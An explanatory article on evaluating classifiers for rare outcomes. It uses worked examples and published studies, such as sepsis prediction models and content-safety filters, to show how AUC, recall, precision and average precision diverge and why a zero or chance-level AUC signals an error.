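# Reading AUC, Recall and Precision for Rare Outcomes, and What Zero or Chance-Level AUC Says About the Evaluation

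## Scores, thresholds and the four kinds of result

A binary classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into two classes, such as heart patients who will die within a month and those who will not. Developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes, test it on other past cases, and summarize its errors in a few numbers. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Recall is the share of cases with the outcome that it catches. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen case without it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier that does well on one of these measures usually does well on the others when the outcome is common, but when it is rare, the results can differ so much between measures that the table looks wrong. Sometimes the table does contain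 an error.

The figures below are invented. They describe two models for an outcome that affects 1 case in 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Model A has 99% accuracy but identifies none of the cases with the outcome. Model B identifies 80% of them, which is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 0, because an AUC of 0 means that every case with the outcome scored below every case without it.

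The first pattern appears in *Predicting the risk of mortality and rehospitalization in heart failure patients* (2024), where three of the ten models for predicting death within one month had accuracies of 0.93 or 0.94 and a recall of 0.0. One of the three, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), also had the highest AUC of the ten, 0.62. A looser example of the second pattern appears in *An Exploratory Study of Machine Learning-Based Open-Angle Glaucoma Detection Using Specific Autoantibodies* (2025). Takada, Ishikawa and colleagues first compared models in PyCaret, a Python tool that trains many classifiers in one run. They saw "anomalous AUC outputs" for several of them, so they rebuilt all sixteen classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning.

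### How a score becomes a flag

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a direct yes or no. A higher score means the case is more likely to belong to the positive class, the outcome the user wants to detect (here, the rare one). The score may be a probability, but Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, allows it to be any real number. The user then sets a threshold and flags every case whose score reaches it.

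Scoring a case and flagging it are separate problems. Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* opens with the example of estimating the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library flags a case if its estimated probability is above 0.5 or, for models that score on a different scale, if its score is above 0.

A threshold of 0.5 works badly for rare outcomes. Suppose that 1% of cases are positive and the scores are calibrated, so that about one in five cases scored 0.2 is positive. A case with twenty times the average risk then scores 0.2 and goes unflagged. If no case is more likely than not to be positive, the model flags nobody, however well it ranks the cases. This alone can produce model A's result. In one scikit-learn example, physicians looking for tumours would rather order some unnecessary tests than miss a cancer,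 so they may want to flag patients at probabilities far below 0.5. In another, based on an insurance company's costs and gains, the best threshold was about 0.02.

### The confusion matrix and its measures

Flagging sorts every case into one of four groups. A true positive is a positive case that the model flagged. A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case that it flagged. A false negative is a positive case that it did not flag, and a true negative is a negative case that it did not flag. The table of these four counts is called the confusion matrix.

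Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, and a model flags 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. This example and the calculations based on it are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Negative | 495 false positives (FP) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

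All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all cases | 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 |
| Recall (also sensitivity, true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 0.05 |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 0.95 |
| Precision (also positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 575 = 0.139 |
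| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 9,485 / 10,000 = 0.9485 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.237 |

A recall of 0.80 with a false positive rate of 0.05 sounds like a good test, and yet six alarms in seven are false. The reason is that recall and the false positive rate each concern one class only, so the relative size of the classes does not enter into them. It does enter into precision, which Sameni writes as

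precision = 1 / (1 + (negatives / positives) × (false positive rate / recall)).

The model is 16 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one (0.80 against 0.05). But negatives outnumber positives 99 to 1, so the flagged group contains 16 true alarms for every 99 false ones. With the same two rates, precision would be 0.64 if 10% of cases were positive and 0.94 if 50% were. Precision reported without prevalence is therefore of little use for predicting how the model would do elsewhere.

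F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so true negatives do not affect it. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that a harmonic mean is low whenever either of its parts is low. In the example, F1 is 0.237, while the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.47.

True negatives dominate accuracy when the outcome is rare. The model in the example makes 515 errors in 10,000 cases, 495 false alarms and 20 misses, for an accuracy of 0.9485. A rule that flagged nobody would make only 100 errors and score 0.99. Compared with flagging nobody, each true alarm removes one error and each false alarm adds one. A model therefore beats that rule on accuracy only if more than half of its alarms are true, a condition that many useful screening tests would fail.

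Liu and colleagues call this the accuracy trap, and published tables contain clear cases of it. *The relevance of lead prioritization* (2025) compared fifteen models that predict which sales leads will become qualified opportunities. About 11.84% of the leads did. A ridge classifier had an accuracy of 0.9015 and a precision of 0.9605, but a recall of only 0.1759. Out of 10,000 leads, it would find 208 of the 1,184 that become opportunities, miss the other 976, and wrongly flag about 9 more. A dummy model that flagged nothing had an accuracy of 0.8816, only about two percentage points lower. The best model in the comparison reached a recall of 0.9586, so the outcome was not especially hard to predict.

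The three heart-failure models with zero recall had a specificity of 0.97, so they flagged about 3% of the patients who survived the month and none of those who died. Their accuracy and specificity together imply that roughly 3% to 4% of patients died. A model that flagged nobody would therefore have had an accuracy of 0.96 or 0.97, higher than that of any of the ten models.

### What changes when the threshold moves

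Sameni points out that once the model and the test set are fixed, the threshold is the only choice left, and it determines all four counts. To illustrate its effect, suppose the scores in the 10,000-case example follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, with centres about two and a half standard deviations apart. At one threshold, these curves give the example's recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.05. The other rows are calculated from the same curves, with counts rounded to whole cases.

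| Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | none (0 / 0) | 0.9900 |
| Very high | 27 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.730 | 0.9917 |
| High | 56 | 99 | 0.56 | 0.361 | 0.9857 |
| As in the example | 80 | 495 | 0.80 | 0.139 | 0.9485 |
| Low | 95 | 1,980 | 0.95 | 0.046 | 0.8015 |
| Below every score | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |

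Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers precision, though in real data precision can rise over short stretches. Of these six thresholds, the one with the best accuracy misses 73 of the 100 positives. F1 is highest one row further down, at 0.44, where the model still misses 44. Accuracy and F1 aren't enough to choose a row, because the choice depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are and how many alarms anyone can follow up. Sameni gives the example of a hospital with limited places for referred patients. With room for 200 referrals, the hospital could not use the threshold in the original example, which produces 575, but could use the next one up, which produces 155.

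The scores are the same in every row, so the AUC is too. This resolves the apparent contradiction in model A. AUC measures how well a model ranks the cases, while recall depends on where the threshold cuts that ranking, so a threshold set too high gives zero recall whatever the AUC. The random forest in the heart-failure study had an AUC of 0.62 and a recall of zero, while another model had an AUC of 0.61, a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of only 0.75. The two models ranked patients about equally poorly, and their recall most likely differed because their scores fell differently around the threshold.

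Model B's AUC of 0 cannot describe the scores that produced its recall, so the AUC calculation is the place to look for the error. Model B has the same accuracy and recall as the 10,000-case example, where the 80 flagged positives all scored above the 9,405 unflagged negatives. That makes 752,400 correctly ordered pairs out of the 990,000 possible pairs of one positive and one negative, so the AUC is at least 0.76. Sameni gives the general rule that AUC cannot be lower than recall × specificity or higher than recall + specificity − recall × specificity. For model B, these limits are 0.76 and 0.99.

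### Training data, test data and folds

All of these measures are meaningful only on cases the model did not learn from. A flexible model can come close to memorising its training data and still do poorly on new cases, so developers hold some cases back as test data. *Machine Learning-Based Multidimensional Health Decline Prediction Framework* (2026), a study of 20,967 Chinese adults aged 45 or over, followed this usual practice, with 70% of the people in the training set and 30% in the test set. It stratified the split so that both sets had the same share of positives, and it did not use the test set until the final evaluation. Cognitive impairment affected 1,229 people (5.86%), so the test set would contain about 370 positives for that outcome.

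Liu and colleagues note that the score from a single split depends a good deal on luck, because the test set may happen to be easy or hard. Cross-validation reduces this problem. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into five equal parts, called folds, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The published score is usually the average over the folds. For a model that detected malignant breast tumours, Liu and colleagues found an average recall of 0.9481 over five folds and 0.9286 in one of them.

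Rare outcomes make the results from each fold much noisier. In the 10,000-case example, each of five stratified folds contains 2,000 cases but only 20 positives, so a single missed positive changes the fold's recall by 0.05. Without stratification, the number of positives per fold would also vary, typically between about 12 and 28.

Prevalence in the cross-validation folds can also differ from real-world prevalence. In the health-decline study, the researchers added artificial positives to the cognitive-impairment training data until there was about one positive for every two negatives, then chose the model's inputs by ten-fold cross-validation on those balanced data. They correctly left the test set at its natural prevalence. A model with the same recall and false positive rate as in the 10,000-case example would have a precision of 0.89 on the balanced data and 0.50 on the test set.

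Averaging over folds does not explain model B's AUC if every fold contains at least one positive case. With an average recall of 0.80 and an average false positive rate of 0.05, applying Sameni's lower limit to each fold still gives an average AUC of at least 0.75. In a fold with no positive cases, recall is 0 divided by 0 and AUC has no pairs to compare, so both are undefined, and the software determines what enters the average.

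## What AUC measures, and why it can be high when most alarms are false

AUC summarizes a curve produced by trying every possible threshold on the same scores. In an invented example with six cases, the two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and the four negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. To trace the curve, we start with a threshold above every score, so that the model flags nobody, then lower it one score at a time and record the recall and false positive rate at each step.

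| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged positive moves the curve up, and each newly flagged negative moves it to the right. At 0.4 the model flags one positive and one negative together, so the curve moves diagonally. A model that ranks well flags most positives before many negatives, so its curve climbs steeply near the left edge.

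The curve can also be drawn with other axes. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) note in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that particle physicists often plot specificity against recall. Many machine-learning papers plot 1 divided by the false positive rate, which makes small differences between strong models easier to see.

### Counting pairs

AUC is the area under this curve, here 0.8125. The same number comes from comparing each positive with each negative, without drawing anything. There are 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives. The positive at 0.4 outscores two negatives, ties with one and falls below one. A tie counts as half, so the total is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 out of 8 pairs, or 0.8125. In general,

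AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal),

where the positive and the negative are random draws from their classes.

The two calculations agree because each pair corresponds to one rectangle of the plot, with a quarter of the plot's width and half its height. The rectangle lies under the curve if the positive scored higher and above the curve if the negative did. If they tied, the diagonal cuts the rectangle in half. Sameni proves the equivalence for continuous scores, where ties have zero probability, but real models can produce many ties. A small decision tree, for example, may output only a dozen different scores.

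Since the height of the curve is recall, AUC is also the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, with every rate weighted equally. When positives are rare, most of those rates are too high to be useful. In the 10,000-case example from the previous section, a false positive rate of 0.05 meant 495 false alarms for 80 true ones, and 95% of the curve's width lies beyond that point. The bell curves used in that example still give an AUC of 0.96.

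### The same AUC at different thresholds

Changing the threshold only moves the model to another point on the same curve, so a published AUC doesn't show which threshold the developer used or which one a user should choose.

Howard and colleagues add that two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold of interest. Suppose a second model for the 10,000 cases also has bell-curve scores and an AUC of 0.96, but its scores are twice as spread out for positives as for negatives.

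| False alarms among 9,900 negatives | Positives caught by the first model | Positives caught by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (1%) | 56 | 79 |
| 495 (5%) | 80 | 87 |
| 1,980 (20%) | 95 | 94 |
| 4,950 (50%) | 99 | 98 |

A hospital that can follow up 200 alarms should clearly prefer the second model, but that model's AUC is no higher. The second model is better at low false positive rates and slightly worse at high ones. The hospital would never operate at the high rates, but they span enough of the curve to cancel out the gain at low rates.

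### Precision at different prevalences

AUC does not depend on prevalence either. Replacing each of the four negatives in the six-case example with 100 copies gives 400 negatives and 800 pairs. The positives win 650 of those pairs, so the AUC is still 0.8125. At a threshold of 0.4, however, the model still raises two true alarms, but its false alarms increase from two to 200, so its precision falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

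Bayes' rule gives the precision at any prevalence. Among all cases, the share that is both positive and flagged is recall × prevalence. The share that is both negative and flagged is false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the positive part of everything flagged:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Dividing the top and bottom by recall × prevalence gives Sameni's version from the previous section. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by recall / false positive rate, which is 16 if recall is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.05. Odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 16 to 999. The table applies these two rates to 100,000 cases. Its last column gives the false positive rate at which half the alarms would be true, with recall still at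 0.80.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False positive rate needed for precision of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 0.64 | 0.089 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 0.14 | 0.0081 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

As prevalence falls from 10% to 0.1%, the number of true alarms drops a hundredfold, while the number of false alarms barely changes because most cases are negative throughout that range.

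The last column also shows that precision can improve a lot while AUC rises only slightly. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the model in the table has an AUC of 0.96. Two better models of the same kind might have AUCs of 0.99 and 0.998. At 0.1% prevalence and 80% recall, the three models would have precisions of about 0.016, 0.09 and 0.5.

### Scores that are not probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether they are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual share of positives. Dividing all the scores in the six-case example by ten leaves the AUC at 0.8125, but the highest score falls to 0.09, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nobody. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that AUC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, whatever scores the actual model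 gives. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is useful either, because a forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell patients apart.

Calibration matters most to users who set their threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everyone whose risk is above 5%. That works only if a predicted risk of 0.05 separates patients whose true risk is above 5% from those whose true risk is below it. Flores and colleagues point out that the model can be miscalibrated at other risk levels without affecting this decision.

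A change in prevalence also makes a model's scores miscalibrated. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a patient a well-calibrated score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, the odds should be 4 to 99, a probability of about 0.04. Flores and colleagues give the general form of this correction, for cases where the disease becomes more or less common but patients with and without it look the same as before. The correction changes every score but keeps their order, so it doesn't change the AUC.

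### The case for AUC

Independence from prevalence is also the main argument for AUC. Researchers who study a rare disease often collect extra positives, because a random sample would contain too few. Precision measured with these added positives would be far higher than in the clinic, while AUC can stay the same. Researchers can also use AUC to compare results between hospitals with different disease rates, where precision would depend on both the quality of the model and the local rate.

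Some users only need a ranking. A clinic that will eventually see everyone on its waiting list may want to know how often a model would put a patient with the disease ahead of one without it, which is exactly what AUC measures. Low precision isn't a problem for this use, because the clinic isn't using the model to raise alarms.

Sameni's result that prevalence leaves the ROC curve unchanged holds only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. In practice, a different prevalence often means different patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital encounters. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Emergency visits that ended without admission made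 up 68% of the encounters, so much of the overall figure probably came from separating very sick people from people well enough to go home. Comparing AUCs between hospitals is fair only if the negatives are about equally hard to tell from the positives at each.

### The RARE25 challenge

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly examine patients with a camera to look for neoplasia, abnormal growth that is or may become cancer. Few examinations find any. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early neoplasia in images from these examinations.

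The organizers released 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed neoplasia. They tested the final entries of 11 teams on 26,408 hidden images, of which 3,232 (12%) showed neoplasia. To imitate routine practice, they built 1,000 resampled test sets, each with all 23,176 negatives and one positive per 100 negatives. They ranked the teams by precision at the threshold that caught 90% of positives.

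The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUC of 0.920 and a precision of 0.320 on the full test set. On the resampled sets its median precision was 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for every true one, and no team reached 0.04. The model and its scores were the same in both tests, so the drop must come from the lower prevalence. A precision of 0.320 on the full set implies a false positive rate of about 0.27. At that rate, with 1 positive per 100 negatives, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 0.033, close to the measured value.

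The winners had recalibrated their model for the expected 1-to-100 imbalance. Recalibration can make the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it cannot improve precision at 90% recall if it leaves the images ranked in the same order.

Another entry shows how sharply false alarms can rise when a model has to find more of the positives. A team from the University of York reported 97.25% accuracy, 0.78 precision and 0.66 recall on images it had held back from training. These figures fit a model that found 21 of 32 positives with 6 false alarms. To reach 90% recall, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0078, which reduced precision to 0.089. That works out at 29 positives found and about 297 false alarms, or roughly 290 more false alarms for eight more positives.

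### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case in medicine is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a company that makes electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model ranked patients weakly, with an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 on its scale of 0 to 100, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 alerts, 843 were true, a precision of 12%.

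Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

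*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in later external tests. According to Dutta and colleagues, the 0.47 came from a study that counted only predictions made before treatment began; without that restriction, the AUC in that study was 0.62. TechTarget reported that a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a US health system, put the model's AUC at 0.65.

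In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system tunes on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | AUC | False positive rate | Precision |
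|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 0.07 to 0.14. The new version roughly doubled that precision, but about three in four of its alarms were still false even at the best site.

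MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If the model kept its MetroHealth recall and false positive rate at Oregon's sepsis rate, its precision would be about 0.5. AUC is the better measure for judging where the model works best, but a nurse at MetroHealth who has to answer the alarms would care more that four in five are false. The threshold needed for the same recall also ranges from 14 to 37 across sites, so a score of 30 triggers an alarm in Michigan but not at MetroHealth.

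Prevalence depends on how the outcome is defined as well as on the hospital. The table counts patients who develop sepsis at any point in the stay. Wong and colleagues also tested whether sepsis followed within four hours of a given score. This outcome is much rarer because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.86, but precision at the same thresholds was only 0.02 to 0.04. With a 12-hour window, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case found. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced their number considerably, but precision stayed low.

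Dutta and colleagues found that AUC and precision can move in opposite directions on the same patients. They tested the second version's scores against different definitions of sepsis, using a threshold for each that balanced recall against the false positive rate. Under the definition in US hospital quality reporting, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUC was 0.94 and the precision was 6.8%. Under the definition Epic had used for training, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 and the precision was 11.4%. The scores were also poorly calibrated, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. No threshold gave a precision above 50%.

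### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

One alternative to AUC is to choose the highest tolerable false positive rate and report recall at that rate. This measure uses a single point on the ROC curve, so it leaves out the intolerable false positive rates that AUC includes. Like AUC, it does not depend on prevalence.

Developers of filters for harmful requests to language models have begun to report recall at a capped false-positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares Iris, a model that reviews conversations, with several others after setting each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and a DeepSeek model caught 46.6%, although their F1 scores were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. The developers set the thresholds on the same items they used to measure recall, so thresholds fixed in advance might do slightly worse, but that would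 hardly close the gap of 32 percentage points.

Even a 5% limit on the false positive rate is loose when the outcome is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with Iris's recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 1.5%.

Precision can be high on a test set even if most alarms would be false in real use. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI models for cybersecurity, tested a detector on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones. The detector's AUC was 0.966. When a second model reviewed the uncertain cases, the combination had a recall of 0.944, a false positive rate of 0.148 and a precision of 0.984. Precision was high mainly because 90% of the test requests were harmful. If 1% were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.06. Real traffic might be easier to classify, since the benign requests in this test were adversarial and harder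 to tell from attacks than ordinary questions.

A test with 210 benign requests also cannot measure very low false positive rates, because one false alarm changes the rate by about half a percentage point. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model with 80% recall needs a false positive rate of 0.08% for half of its alarms to be true. Checking for a rate that low would take many thousands of benign requests.

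*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, handles this problem well. It reports AUC, recall and the false positive rate, then calculates precision for assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The calculation uses the pessimistic ends of the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of recall and false positive rate that fit the test data. If it used the measured rates instead, the calculated precision of a detector with no false alarms in a small test would be 100% at every prevalence. But a detector that raises no false alarms on 200 harmless messages could still have a true false positive rate as high as 1.9%. With a recall of 0.80 and a prevalence of 1%, its precision could then be as low as 0.30.

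## Precision-recall curves, and whether they should replace AUC

A single precision value describes a model at only one threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis. A strong model's curve stays close to the top until recall is nearly 1. In the six-case example from the previous section, the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the curve has five points, one for each distinct score.

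| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Average precision reduces the curve to one number. It weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there:

average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth threshold, counting from the highest, and R₀ is 0. Only the thresholds 0.9 and 0.4 add any recall in the example, so average precision is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75. When no two cases share a score, there is a simpler way to get the same number. Go down the ranked list, stop at each positive, note what share of the cases so far are positive, and average those shares.

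Many papers report an "AUPRC", the area under the precision-recall curve. Average precision is one way of estimating that area.

### The chance level

A random ranking has about the same share of positives at any depth, so its average precision is close to the prevalence. An average precision of 0.10 is therefore no better than chance if 10% of cases are positive, but a hundred times the chance level if 0.1% are. The chance level for AUC, by contrast, is 0.5 at any prevalence.

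The chance level can also be deceptively high. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting when a reinforcement-learning system is in conditions unlike those it was trained on. About 67% of the labels in its raw data are positive, so a useless detector would score about 0.67. The benchmark instead uses balanced comparisons, which lower the chance level to about 0.5.

In very small samples, the average precision expected by chance is higher than the prevalence. With 2 positives among 100 cases, random orderings have a mean average precision of 0.061, about three times the prevalence, because a positive that lands near the top by luck raises the score a lot.

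### Equal AUC, unequal average precision

Suppose two invented models each rank the same 100 cases, of which 2 are positive.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the two positives | 1 and 21 | 10 and 12 |
| Negatives ranked above each positive | 0 and 19 | 9 and 10 |
| AUC | 177 / 196 = 0.903 | 177 / 196 = 0.903 |
| Precision at each positive | 1/1 and 2/21 | 1/10 and 2/12 |
| Average precision | 0.548 | 0.133 |

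Both models put 19 of the 196 pairs in the wrong order, so their AUCs are equal. Model C's average precision is four times as high because its top-ranked case is a positive.

Which model is better depends on how many cases the user can check. A user who can check five cases would find one positive with model C and none with model D, while one who can check 15 would find both positives with model D but only one with model C. Model C has the higher average precision regardless of how many cases the user can check.

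### The case for precision-recall curves

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) compared two algorithms on cancer-detection data with few positives. The ROC curves looked similar and close to ideal, but the precision-recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that both had a lot of room for improvement. The two types of curve differed in this way because negatives were so numerous.

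Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a fixed data set, each point on a model's ROC curve corresponds to a point on its precision-recall curve, except where recall is zero. If one model's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. The model with the higher AUC can therefore have the smaller precision-recall area only when the curves cross, as they do for models C and D. Davis and Goadrich built a more extreme case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking had the lower AUC, 0.813 against 0.875, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.514 against 0.038, because it placed over half of the positives near the top.

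In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two models that both had an AUC of 0.8. They called one "good early retrieval" and the other "poor early retrieval", because the first had more of its positives near the top of the list. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the poor-early-retrieval model produced about 1,600 false alarms by the time it had identified 500 positives. The score distributions they used imply about 625 false alarms for the other model at the same recall.

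They then tested five programs on a search for genes that encode microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. The test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and the largest precision-recall area, 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that every program except MiRFinder came close to random performance in precision. That is too harsh on RNAmicro, whose precision-recall area was more than six times the chance level, which equals the prevalence of 0.8%. But anyone planning to test the top candidates in a laboratory would have had good reason to prefer MiRFinder, even though RNAmicro had the higher AUC.

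Recent guides repeat the advice. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* says the precision-recall curve is often more informative for skewed data, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that AUC does not reflect the absolute number of errors.

### The reply of McDermott and colleagues

The best-developed objection comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their target is the claim that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They start by writing the two areas in matching form:

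AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)].

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, E is the average over such positives, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and F(t) is the share of all cases flagged at that threshold. By Bayes' rule, (1 − prevalence) × FPR(t) / F(t) is the share of flagged cases that are false positives, which is one minus precision.

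Both formulas therefore average a kind of error over the positives. For AUC, the error is the share of negatives that rank above the positive. These shares are 0/98 and 19/98 in model C, and 9/98 and 10/98 in model D, so the average is 0.097 for both. For average precision, the error is the share of false alarms in the list down to that positive. These shares are 0/1 and 19/21 in model C, with an average of 0.452, and 9/10 and 10/12 in model D, with an average of 0.867. The false alarm counts add up to 19 in both models, but average precision divides each count by the length of the list down to that positive, so false alarms near the top add more to the error.

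McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible ranking mistake, a negative directly above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, here 1/196, but the gain in average precision depends on position. If the positive moves up to rank k, the gain is the precision at its old rank divided by k times the number of positives. With two positives, moving the top one from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.25, while moving model C's lower positive from rank 21 to rank 20 adds 0.0024.

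The paper states as a theorem that fixing a higher-scoring mistake always adds more to the precision-recall area. Model D is a counterexample. Moving its upper positive from rank 10 to rank 9 adds 0.0056 to average precision, while moving its lower positive from rank 12 to rank 11 adds 0.0076. The proof accounts for the false alarm that disappears but not for the list down to that positive becoming one case shorter. Fixing a higher-scoring mistake still tends to add more, because the gain shrinks as the rank number rises and precision falls, and precision is usually lower further down the list.

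#### The fairness argument

This tendency matters if a model ranks people from groups with different prevalences. People in the lower-prevalence group usually get lower scores, so fixing mistakes among them adds little to average precision. A developer who picks the model with the highest average precision may therefore get one that improves mostly for the higher-prevalence group.

McDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that is perfectly calibrated for one group. As that group's prevalence shrinks towards zero, the probability that the most valuable fix lies entirely within the other group approaches 1. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a data set of fixed size, a group with almost zero prevalence will usually have no positives and therefore no ranking mistakes to fix, whichever measure the developer uses.

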